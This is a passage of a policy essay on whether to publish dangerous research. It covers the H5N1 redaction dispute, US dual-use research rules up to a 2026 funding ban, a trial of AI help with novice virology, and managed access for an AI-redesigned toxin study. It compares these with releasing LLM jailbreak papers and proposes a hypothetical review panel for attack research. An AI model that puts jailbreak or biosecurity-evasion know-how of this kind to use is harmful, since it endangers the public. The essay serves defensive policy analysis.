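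H5N1 had been killing birds around the world since 1997 and sometimes infected people who handled them. UPI (2012) reported that about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, although the true death rate was probably lower because the figure left out unconfirmed cases. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between people. In 2006 a panel of experts told the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that researchers should find out, and NIH later funded both groups. One of those experts recalled that the panel had considered laboratory safety closely, but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

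### The vote to redact

Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, in language that alarmed security officials. The two groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the health department, which consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) (Ehrlich, *H5N1*, 2014). The NSABB advises the US government on dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. It had no legal power to stop a journal from publishing.

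The board deliberated for more than five weeks and voted unanimously for redaction. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the advice public on 20 December. The government accepted the advice and said it was working on a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them.

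The board had never recommended such a restriction before. In 2005 it had supported full publication of two papers on the 1918 flu virus, which its acting chair, Paul Keim, later partly regretted. Another member, Arturo Casadevall, was at first uncomfortable with redacting the H5N1 papers but accepted it after deciding that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were published, the same reason MLCommons later gave for withholding its jailbreaks.

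The board also thought a redacted paper would preserve most of the benefit. The important finding was that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and governments could prepare for that without knowing how to make the virus. In terms of the ladder of release, the board wanted to publish that finding without the full method.

Fouchier argued that if health officials knew which genetic changes to look for, they could spot a dangerous strain in birds and stamp out the outbreak. If that failed, researchers would at least have had extra months to test vaccines and drugs. Keim doubted that anyone could detect such a virus in time to stop it, and thought the existing vaccines and drugs were inadequate. A warning is much less useful if nobody can act on it, just as publishing a software flaw does little good if the vendor cannot write a patch.

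Fouchier also thought the papers would be of little help to terrorists, because terrorists had much easier options and similar methods were already in the literature (remarks collected in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*). Enemark (2017) responds well to the point about the literature in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, arguing that a paper gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which can save a reader a lot of time and reduce the skill they need. AI models can now do some of that gathering, so a single paper may add less than it did in 2012, but only because the rest of the literature has become easier to use.

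Some critics worried more about accidents than terrorism, because publication could lead less careful laboratories to repeat the work. Enemark cites an estimate that the chance of a scientist somewhere becoming infected by accident approaches 20% over ten years. Fouchier answered that research had never set off a pandemic. The danger was that an honest reader could start one by repeating the flu work. The SHA-1 case has no close equivalent, because repeating that attack out of curiosity endangered nobody.

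### A pause and a meeting in Geneva

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop some of their work for 60 days. According to NIH (2012), the pause covered experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and any work with viruses that already did. It lasted about a year and gave governments time to discuss future experiments, but it did not settle what to do with the two finished manuscripts.

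The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva in February. They concluded that publishing the complete papers later would benefit public health more than publishing parts of them quickly. They also extended the pause, as CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported.

Most of the experts were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose own papers were at stake. Imperiale (2012), a virologist on the NSABB, observed that this group, made up largely of scientists, had reached a different conclusion from the board, which had a broader membership. Flu researchers were well placed to judge what would help them track the virus, but they were less obviously the right people to judge the security risk.

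### What changed by March

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned both researchers and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The change came partly from better information about the viruses. In Geneva, the researchers had explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which some people had not understood. Kawaoka's virus was also milder than Fouchier's, which helps explain why even the members most worried about Fouchier's paper accepted Kawaoka's.

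The majority and minority disagreed about both the danger and the benefit of Fouchier's paper. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out their reasons.

| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not, because the virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain |
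| Would it help public health? | It could improve surveillance and guide decisions about vaccines | Probably not soon, and it could distract people from more important changes in wild viruses |
| What about other countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation on flu | Cooperation mattered, but did not outweigh the risk |

The majority still thought some information was too dangerous to publish, and said the paper should not include anything further that would help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Osterholm complained afterwards that Fouchier had described exactly this kind of unpublished result at the meeting. He predicted that the board would face the same problem with the next paper.

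The board also had fewer options by March. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told members that nobody could set up a system for sharing the details selectively in the time available, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A member who preferred redaction but thought full publication better than none could have voted for redaction in November and full publication in March without changing their mind about the risk.

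Keim said after the vote that several members still preferred redaction, and he described even the 12 who had supported publication as uneasy. The March vote was therefore not a finding that full publication was better than giving the details to vetted readers. The board never had a working system for vetted access to compare with full publication.

Some board members also complained about the process. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous and wanted more time to study what the researchers presented. Osterholm thought the presentations were slanted towards publication. NIH had funded the research, managed the board and funded some of its members. Imperiale admitted he had thought about the possible consequences of voting against NIH's interests, but voted for publication on its merits. Anthony Fauci, who headed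 the NIH institute that funded the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

Ehrlich, a retired judge who was another of the six dissenters, later proposed replacing the board with an independent commission. The agency that had funded a project would have only a limited part in discussing it. Like many people on both sides, Ehrlich also wanted reviews to begin before the experiments. The US government had issued a similar policy on the first day of the March meeting.

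### Why vetted readers never got the details

Everyone on the board, including the dissenters, said there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive results with selected people. This is now usually called managed access, where only applicants who pass a check get the sensitive details. The government had promised something similar in December but faced several obstacles.

Export law was also a problem for the plan to remove details from the papers and share them only with people who needed them. The United States generally exempts published fundamental research from export licences, but Orr explains in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* that unpublished research may not qualify. Removing the details could therefore make it illegal to share them abroad without a licence. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a later analysis of research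 on a different virus, notes that even a conversation with someone outside the country could need one. The health officials who most needed the details worked in countries where H5N1 was spreading, so the restriction would have affected the people the plan was meant to help.

Collins also pointed to freedom-of-information laws in other countries. Under those laws, a health ministry that had promised to keep a method secret might have to give it to anyone who asked.

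Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. Countries with outbreaks had been sending virus samples to foreign laboratories, and in 2011, after years of argument, WHO members had agreed on rules for sharing samples and the knowledge gained from them. Some of the countries that had supplied viruses objected that they might now be refused the results. If they stopped sending samples, surveillance could suffer more than it would from the missing details. Enemark adds that other governments might become suspicious of a government that hid methods it considered relevant to biological weapons.

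Someone would also have had to run the system for sharing the omitted details, which meant deciding who qualified, checking applicants, sending out the material and responding to leaks. Kenneth Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, said no agency was willing to do this. Before agreeing to leave out the details, the editor of *Science* wanted a way to get them to scientists and health officials who needed them, so the journal's cooperation depended on such a system.

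These obstacles were serious, but most of them only made it hard to build a system in a few months. The NSABB had recommended planning for restricted publication in 2007, and nobody had done much about it. The plan to share the H5N1 methods only with vetted readers failed before anyone was vetted, so it provides no evidence about whether those readers would have leaked them. Managed access later worked for a study of AI-designed toxins.

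Enemark's alternative to cutting the paper was a government permit for "targeted export", which would let the researcher send the whole paper to named recipients. Scientists would then not have to work from an incomplete method. But Enemark would also send the findings to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, to show that nobody was hiding a weapons programme. That might reassure honest governments, but it would also give the method to any member government that wanted such a programme.

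A jailbreak that works only on a few companies' hosted models should be easier to share selectively than the H5N1 findings, because the flu researchers had to consider health ministries and laboratories all over the world.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so he needed more than US approval to publish. In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. The government relied on a 2009 EU regulation meant to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Submitting the paper to *Science*, an American journal, counted as an export. The maximum penalty for deliberately ignoring the rule was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

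Enemark calls this the first time a government in Europe had required a researcher to get a licence before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the gap to the licence, but the NSABB had also asked Fouchier for scientific clarifications, which may explain part of it.

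Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether Fouchier had needed a licence. It argued that the regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain both applied. In September 2013 the district court rejected both arguments, holding that making the virus spread through the air was a practical goal and that the study went beyond known methods. The court took *Science*'s interest in the paper as a sign that the findings were new. By that reasoning, the public-domain exemption would cover almost nothing worth publishing in a leading journal.

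The court also ruled that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. Fouchier told CIDRAP that hundreds of papers a year could need permits if other EU countries followed the ruling. But the rule applied only to listed pathogens. Fouchier said in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* that H7N9, a bird flu that had killed 43 people that year, was not on the list, so the ruling would not affect planned experiments with it.

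In June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the judgment without deciding whether the licence had been necessary. Kanetake explains in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that the appeal court found Fouchier had suffered no damage, since he had asked for a licence and got one, so the district court should not have heard his claim.

Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped to develop the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, discussed what the annulment meant for Dutch researchers in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The common view was that researchers should still apply for an export licence. Anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to go to court before applying, and risk a long delay to their paper. It was also unclear whether a European journal would need a licence, since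 people outside the EU could read it online within minutes.

### Did publication help?

The benefits that the NSABB listed in 2012 were predictions. The majority itself said that researchers still needed to confirm that knowing the genetic changes would improve surveillance. Five years later, Enemark concluded that there had been too little evidence to estimate either the benefits or the risks, and no common scale for comparing them.

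Later events could test some of the predictions better than others. If these papers led a laboratory to recognise a dangerous strain, or a government to change its vaccine stockpile, there would probably be a record. Even then, someone would have to show that publishing redacted papers and sharing the details privately would not have had the same result.

Misuse is harder to rule out. A failed attempt to copy the experiments could stay secret, and even if it were discovered, investigators might never learn which papers the person responsible had read. Many years without a known attack would be weak evidence that publishing was safe, because the board was worried about a rare event with enormous consequences. Such a period would also fit Fouchier's view that terrorists had easier options.

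### Hands-on skill and the 2026 trial

The H5N1 dispute resembles the argument over jailbreak papers because in both cases the written method is the dangerous part. But someone with a flu paper still needs a laboratory, the right materials and experience with such work, while an AI agent with a jailbreak paper needs little more than access to the target model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI models help with the practical part. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

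Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

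| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed all three core tasks, which was the main result. They may have helped with growing cells. The AI group did better at that task, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it only among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner.

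Assembling DNA went less well, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to describe in writing.

The main result is much weaker evidence than "no significant difference" might suggest. Hong and colleagues sized the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI making people anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish.

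Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress, where they had more data. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

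The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials without attracting attention, and did the steps as separate tasks rather than as one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

The results for the internet group may be the most relevant to publication. Those 76 people had the equipment and could read the published literature and watch videos, yet only five completed the core tasks. A beginner clearly needed much more than the text to produce the virus. Most jailbreaks now do not require much more than the paper, so researchers cannot defend publishing them with virology's argument about practical skill.

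The trial is less useful for judging the 2012 decision, because Casadevall and the dissenters were not thinking only of beginners. A trained virologist would already have much of the skill that the participants lacked. Hong and colleagues point out that experts are also better at noticing when a model is wrong and asking a better question. AI might therefore help them more. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" idea, the greatest danger would come from people with some training, whom the trial excluded.

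The models in the trial are also well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving and people are getting better at using them. The trial did not test AI with equipment that automates laboratory work. If such equipment could do the tasks that most participants failed, a published method in virology would become more like a published jailbreak, and the six dissenters' case for withholding it would be stronger than it was in 2012.

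## United States rules for dual-use research of concern

The government's advisers saw the H5N1 papers after both groups had finished their experiments, so they could debate only the text. In March 2012, the US government told its agencies to look for dual-use research of concern among the projects they funded, to catch such problems earlier. It revised the rules several times, and in July 2026 it replaced them with a policy that bans federal funding for some of this research.

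### How a review works

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), the last version before the ban, sets out the procedure most clearly. In its broader category, a project needed review if it used a pathogen or toxin from an official list, specialists would expect it to produce one of nine listed outcomes, and someone could misuse the results to do serious harm with little or no further work. The outcomes included making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. A study that only described a listed virus would not qualify, and neither would one that made a harmless, unlisted microbe hardier.

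A stricter category covered projects likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous to people, or to bring back an extinct one, whether or not the pathogen was on the list.

A review went through five steps:

1. The lead scientist compared the project with the rules and told the funding agency about any possible match when applying for a grant.
2. If the agency was considering the grant, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution decided whether the rules applied.
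3. The committee and the scientist weighed the risks and benefits and drafted a risk mitigation plan.
4. The agency reviewed both documents. For pandemic pathogens, a panel from the parent department reviewed them too, and its members could not answer to the head of the body that might fund the work.
5. The experiments in question could start once the agency had approved the plan. If a project strayed into the rules' scope later, the scientist had to stop and begin the review then.

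The separation in step 4 addresses a complaint from 2012, when NIH had both funded the flu research and managed the board that judged it.

A mitigation plan covers how scientists conduct and communicate their research. It can require strong cybersecurity, limits on who enters the laboratory or handles materials, and a warning to journal publishers before the scientists submit a manuscript. Scientists accept these conditions when they accept government funding, so the government has some influence over publication without having any power over journals.

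The government also enforces the rules through funding. COGR, an association of research institutions, notes that NIH funds most of the research covered by the 2024 policy, so its grant terms apply to most of that work. Under the current policy, a scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose existing federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Compliance is also legally "material" to payment, so a false certification could lead to a fraud claim.

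### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 ban

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies begin reviewing the research they fund or conduct on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins |
| 2014 | A companion policy gives research institutions their own duties, and the government pauses funding for some virus studies |
| 2017 | A framework for department-level review of possible pandemic pathogens takes the place of the pause |
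| May 2024 | One policy merges the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules and widens their scope |
| May 2025 | An executive order calls for a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a new policy |
| July 2026 | The new policy replaces all the earlier ones |

One stated aim of the first policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), was to collect information for a better version.

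The 2014 pause had more to do with accidents than with publishing. The Scientist reported that it followed several safety lapses at federal laboratories and stopped funding for new studies meant to give novel functions to the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research.

The 2024 policy was stricter than the rules it merged, but Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Institutions had a year to prepare for it. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

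The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of giving a biological agent one of seven dangerous properties, if the consequences for society could be serious. A single independent review body checks that less clear cases do not fall under the ban. Mitigation plans used to set out how to do risky research more safely, but under the policy they must ensure that the banned kind doesn't happen.

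The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign organisation or person of concern. A White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology instead of restricting them, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

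As of December 2026, the July policy is in force but institutions are still implementing it. The review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-January. Institutions also have until mid-January to set up their own committees. NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

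### Reviewing the project or the paper

Before the work starts, a panel can ask for a weaker virus or a different experiment, or settle what the authors will publish. The NSABB had none of these options in 2012. For pandemic pathogens, the 2024 policy required reviewers to find that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

Early review is limited because it happens before anyone knows the results and relies on scientists to report themselves. As a check on self-reporting, the 2026 policy lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their project is not covered. If a project unexpectedly produces banned research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

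Attack research can usually be reviewed later than flu research, once there is a manuscript. A flu experiment can start an outbreak even if nobody publishes it, so somebody has to review it in advance. Most of the danger from a jailbreak comes with its release, so reviewing the manuscript would catch most of the risk. Earlier review would also be harder, because the researcher may not know beforehand whether any attack will work, and may need no grant and only a few days to find one. Early review makes more sense for projects that are dangerous before publication, such as attacking other people's live systems or training a powerful model to write new attacks.

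### What a list misses

A list of known pathogens would not include mirror organisms, for example, because nobody has made one. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new policy, they could in theory threaten all life on Earth, though scientists disagree about whether to ban the research now.

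The 2024 policy might still have covered a mirror microbe through a footnote. If a biological agent had no official safety rating, the institution was supposed to work out how much containment it needed, and a high enough level would bring it under the rules. So even with a list, the policy depended on the institution's judgement for anything new. The 2026 policy replaces the list of pathogens with criteria based on consequences, and names mirror organisms as an example of what it bans.

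Judging research by its consequences can also restrict too much of it. In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, as Huxiu notes. The 2024 policy had expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the choice of projects. Some work on drug-resistant tuberculosis might deserve a review, but it is hard for scientists to predict what a rule this broad covers.

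Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, made a similar complaint about the 2026 policy in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He says the policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it.

Vague rules do more harm when the penalties are heavy. Under the 2026 policy, scientists can lose funding for failing to recognise that their work has become dangerous gain-of-function research. A cautious scientist might report everything, which would overwhelm reviewers, or avoid the research area. A list lets scientists check whether the rules cover their work. The best policy would probably combine a list of predictable cases with a question about consequences for all other work, and would not punish scientists for honest wrong answers.

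### Have the rules worked?

Journals were supposed to provide a second check. In February 2003 a group of editors and scientists, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, said that journals would sometimes have to change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits. Journals later published the methods in two of the hardest cases, the 1918 flu papers and the H5N1 papers.

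That is weak evidence against screening, because the more successful cases may never become public. An editor can privately ask for a cut, and authors who expect trouble can leave something out before they submit. A count of rejected papers would therefore be a poor measure of screening's effect without a count of these changes. The 2026 policy includes only a suggestion that journals "should consider" special procedures, with no request that they report what they find.

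The federal reviews are hard to judge too. Under the 2024 policy, institutions had to publish their procedures but could keep individual cases and mitigation plans private. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted how little the public would learn about the risky research. The new review body has to publish a yearly report on its recommendations. These reports could eventually show how many projects the body changes or stops, but they won't show how many disasters it prevents.

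The drawbacks are easier to see, and researchers complain about them most. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

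Biosecurity critics have said for years that the rules were too weak, and an article from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health cites experts who called the restrictions before the 2024 policy "insufficient to ensure safety and security". A large gap remains because the rules depend on federal funding. Institutions that receive it must now report risky work paid for by others, but a company that receives no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. According to the 2026 policy, closing the gap requires a new law, and the policy leaves the options to a working group.

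### A counterpart for attack research

A review system for attack research would need a trigger, a reviewer, a means of enforcement and an exemption for defenders. The hypothetical design below adapts the biology rules and borrows a few parts from other people's proposals.

The trigger should list harms, not AI models, because a list of models would be out of date within months. Carrie Wolinetz made the general point about biology in Senate testimony: policy seldom moves as fast as science, so oversight has to be flexible (Wolinetz (2024)). A paper would need review if the answer to all three of these questions were yes:

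- Would the attack defeat a safeguard against a listed harm, such as help with weapons of mass harm or control of systems that many people depend on?
- Does it work on systems in use today, with no fix in place?
- Can a paper-to-code agent produce a working attack from the draft?

A reviewer can answer the third question by experiment. They could give the draft to a strong agent on an isolated computer, then repeat the test with parts of the method removed, much as Wu and colleagues did with excerpts from jailbreak papers. A failed attempt shows only what that agent could do at the time, so partial success should count as a yes. Biology has no equally safe way to test whether a reader could follow a method.

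These questions would miss a tool such as Jailbreak Foundry, which is mainly a way to run other people's attacks. The trigger therefore also needs a question about whether the release would make many other attacks much easier. That question is vague, so nobody should be penalized for answering it wrongly in good faith.

The reviewers should include people who understand the attack and people who understand the harm, such as a virologist for a jailbreak involving viruses. Nobody should vote on a paper about their own employer's model, but the developer should say whether a fix is coming. The coordination centre that Longpre and Appel describe could host the panel, since it would already handle confidential reports. Conference ethics committees could deal with easy cases, but they see a paper only after submission, when its authors may already have posted it online.

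Reviews of attack research would need to be faster than reviews in biology. Under the 2024 policy, an institution had 90 days to submit its mitigation plan after deciding that the rules applied, and the agency aimed to finish its review within another 90. A panel for attack research would need to answer within a week or two, because other people would often find the same flaw if it took longer.

Enforcement is the hardest part, because grant conditions would reach many American universities, but attack researchers also work for companies, for themselves and abroad. Conferences and journals can impose the same condition on all of them. Model developers could require review before granting special access, but this wouldn't affect open-weight models. A US law against publishing could reach domestic companies, but it would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

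Rewards might work better than penalties. Longpre and Appel's proposal includes a promise not to sue, which could extend to anyone who accepts a review. The panel could also rerun the attack and issue a dated certificate that it works. Researchers would then get credit for the discovery even if they had to withhold the method.

An exemption for defensive work is harder to write for attack research than for biology. The 2026 policy still allows the development of essential medicines, and according to The Dispatch, gain-of-function research aimed at countermeasures did not need review under the 2024 policy. A new drug is separate from the virus it treats, whereas in attack research the attack is itself the test of the defence. Nearly every author of attack research also has a defensive purpose, so exempting that purpose would exempt almost all of the work.

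Exempting particular actions would be better. Researchers should not have to wait for a panel before they privately report a flaw to whoever can fix it, test their own systems, rerun public attacks, or publish a patch or a way to detect an attack. Even a patch can reveal a flaw, as the cohttp case suggests, but delaying it would leave users exposed for longer. If attackers are already using a flaw, defenders should immediately get whatever they need to block it.

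Suppose a student uses a well-known technique to make a houseplant app mistake a fern for a cactus. Two of the three answers are yes, because the attack works on a current app and an agent could easily repeat it. The third is no, because the attack defeats no safeguard against a listed harm and makes no other attack easier. The student answers the questions on a form and publishes the paper and code the same day.

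Suppose a team finds a reliable way to make several current models, one of them open-weight, give expert help with a biological weapon. No fix exists, and an agent can rebuild the attack from the draft within an hour. The panel would send the full method to the developers at once and rerun the attack confidentially. It would let the team disclose that the weakness exists and publish the success rates and the panel's certificate, but not the method.

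The companies that host their own models might have a fix within weeks, and the panel could then test the attack again. Copies of the open-weight model would stay vulnerable, so the panel might have to withhold the method for years, until those copies were no more useful to an attacker than other freely available tools. A university team that wanted a conference paper and future grants would probably accept that delay, but an independent researcher who wanted neither could post the whole method online without contacting the panel.

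## The AI-designed toxin study and managed access

Withholding part of a paper works better when the people who need the missing part have a way to get it. The H5N1 researchers had no such system in 2012, but a study published in *Science* in October 2025 did. In it, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft, DNA companies and biosecurity groups reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA companies use to check orders. Anyone can read the paper, but people who want the most sensitive data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

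A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the matching DNA from a company. Many companies compare the order with known toxins and viruses before filling it. AI design tools weaken this check because they can produce a protein that looks unfamiliar but may still act like the toxin it was based on.

### Two years from discovery to publication

Wittmann and Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found the problem while preparing an example for a workshop. They used AI to redesign the poison ricin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of the redesigned versions through their checks, and virtually all of them passed. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), a White House biosecurity official brought the write-up to the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

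| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann discover the flaw and tell a few companies and officials |
| Within about two weeks | The makers of the main screening tools have a first fix |
| Until mid-2024 | The team secretly tests many more proteins and improves the fixes |
| July 2024 | The team gives details of the flaw and the fixes to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members |
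| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint that leaves out much of the detail |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper, with some of the detail restored |

The team borrowed this procedure from software security. Jacob Beal, whose employer makes one of the screening tools, helped decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told.

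Unlike Project Zero, the team set no deadline. A 90-day limit would have expired in early 2024, months before the full consortium heard about the flaw. Deciding what to publish took longer than the fixes. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the team expanded the paper within two months, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

The delay probably put few people in danger, since the main tools received a first fix almost immediately. It mostly affected other researchers, who had to argue about the risk without good evidence. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, who co-wrote the paper, said on the podcast that protein designers found the work much more convincing than earlier warnings because it included data.

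### What the software caught before and after

After ricin, the team tested 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins under export controls or similar restrictions and 10 came from viruses. It generated about 76,000 redesigned versions and ran them through four screening tools. Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one tool originally flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions. The tools flagged nearly all of the natural proteins.

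Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72% after the fix, while the preprint, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives 97%. The 97% covers only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the original protein. The 72% appears to cover all variants, including many that would probably do nothing. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that the tools still missed about 3% "of variants", but that figure applies only to those rated more likely to work.

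The 97% is the more relevant figure for safety, if the predictions are right. Nobody knows whether they are, because the team never made any of the proteins. Making them just to find out would have been reckless. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) used harmless proteins instead, and concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Testing the rewritten proteins also took considerable time, skill and money.

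The flaw was less dangerous than the first ricin result suggested, and the remaining 3% doesn't measure how many toxins would work. But an attacker would need only one working toxin, and the average doesn't show how the weakest tool performed. The fix also does nothing at companies that don't screen their orders, though attackers using those companies already had no need to redesign a toxin, so the paper didn't help them.

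In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the repaired software could recognise the redesigned proteins from short pieces of the DNA that encodes them. Two of the four tools reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), the length that US guidance had recommended tools handle by October 2026. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

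This is encouraging, but the test used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught when the sequences were whole. It shows that cutting up a detectable sequence doesn't hide it well, but not whether the original gap has been closed. Wittmann and colleagues also warn that this kind of software will stop working if AI can one day design functional proteins that bear very little resemblance to natural ones.

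### Who can see the rest

The access scheme began as a response to peer review. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper as too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech, and the reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. The team then offered to provide those details through IBBIS. Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material.

| Tier | Contents | What it would save an attacker |
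|---|---|---|
| 1 | The redesigned sequences | Generating them |
| 2 | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Finding out which ones get through |
| 3 | The code | Building the whole system |

For each item, the authors asked what someone could do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk. Because the design tools were already free to download, they could publish more than they had in the preprint.

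Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should qualify, and that someone without an institution can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

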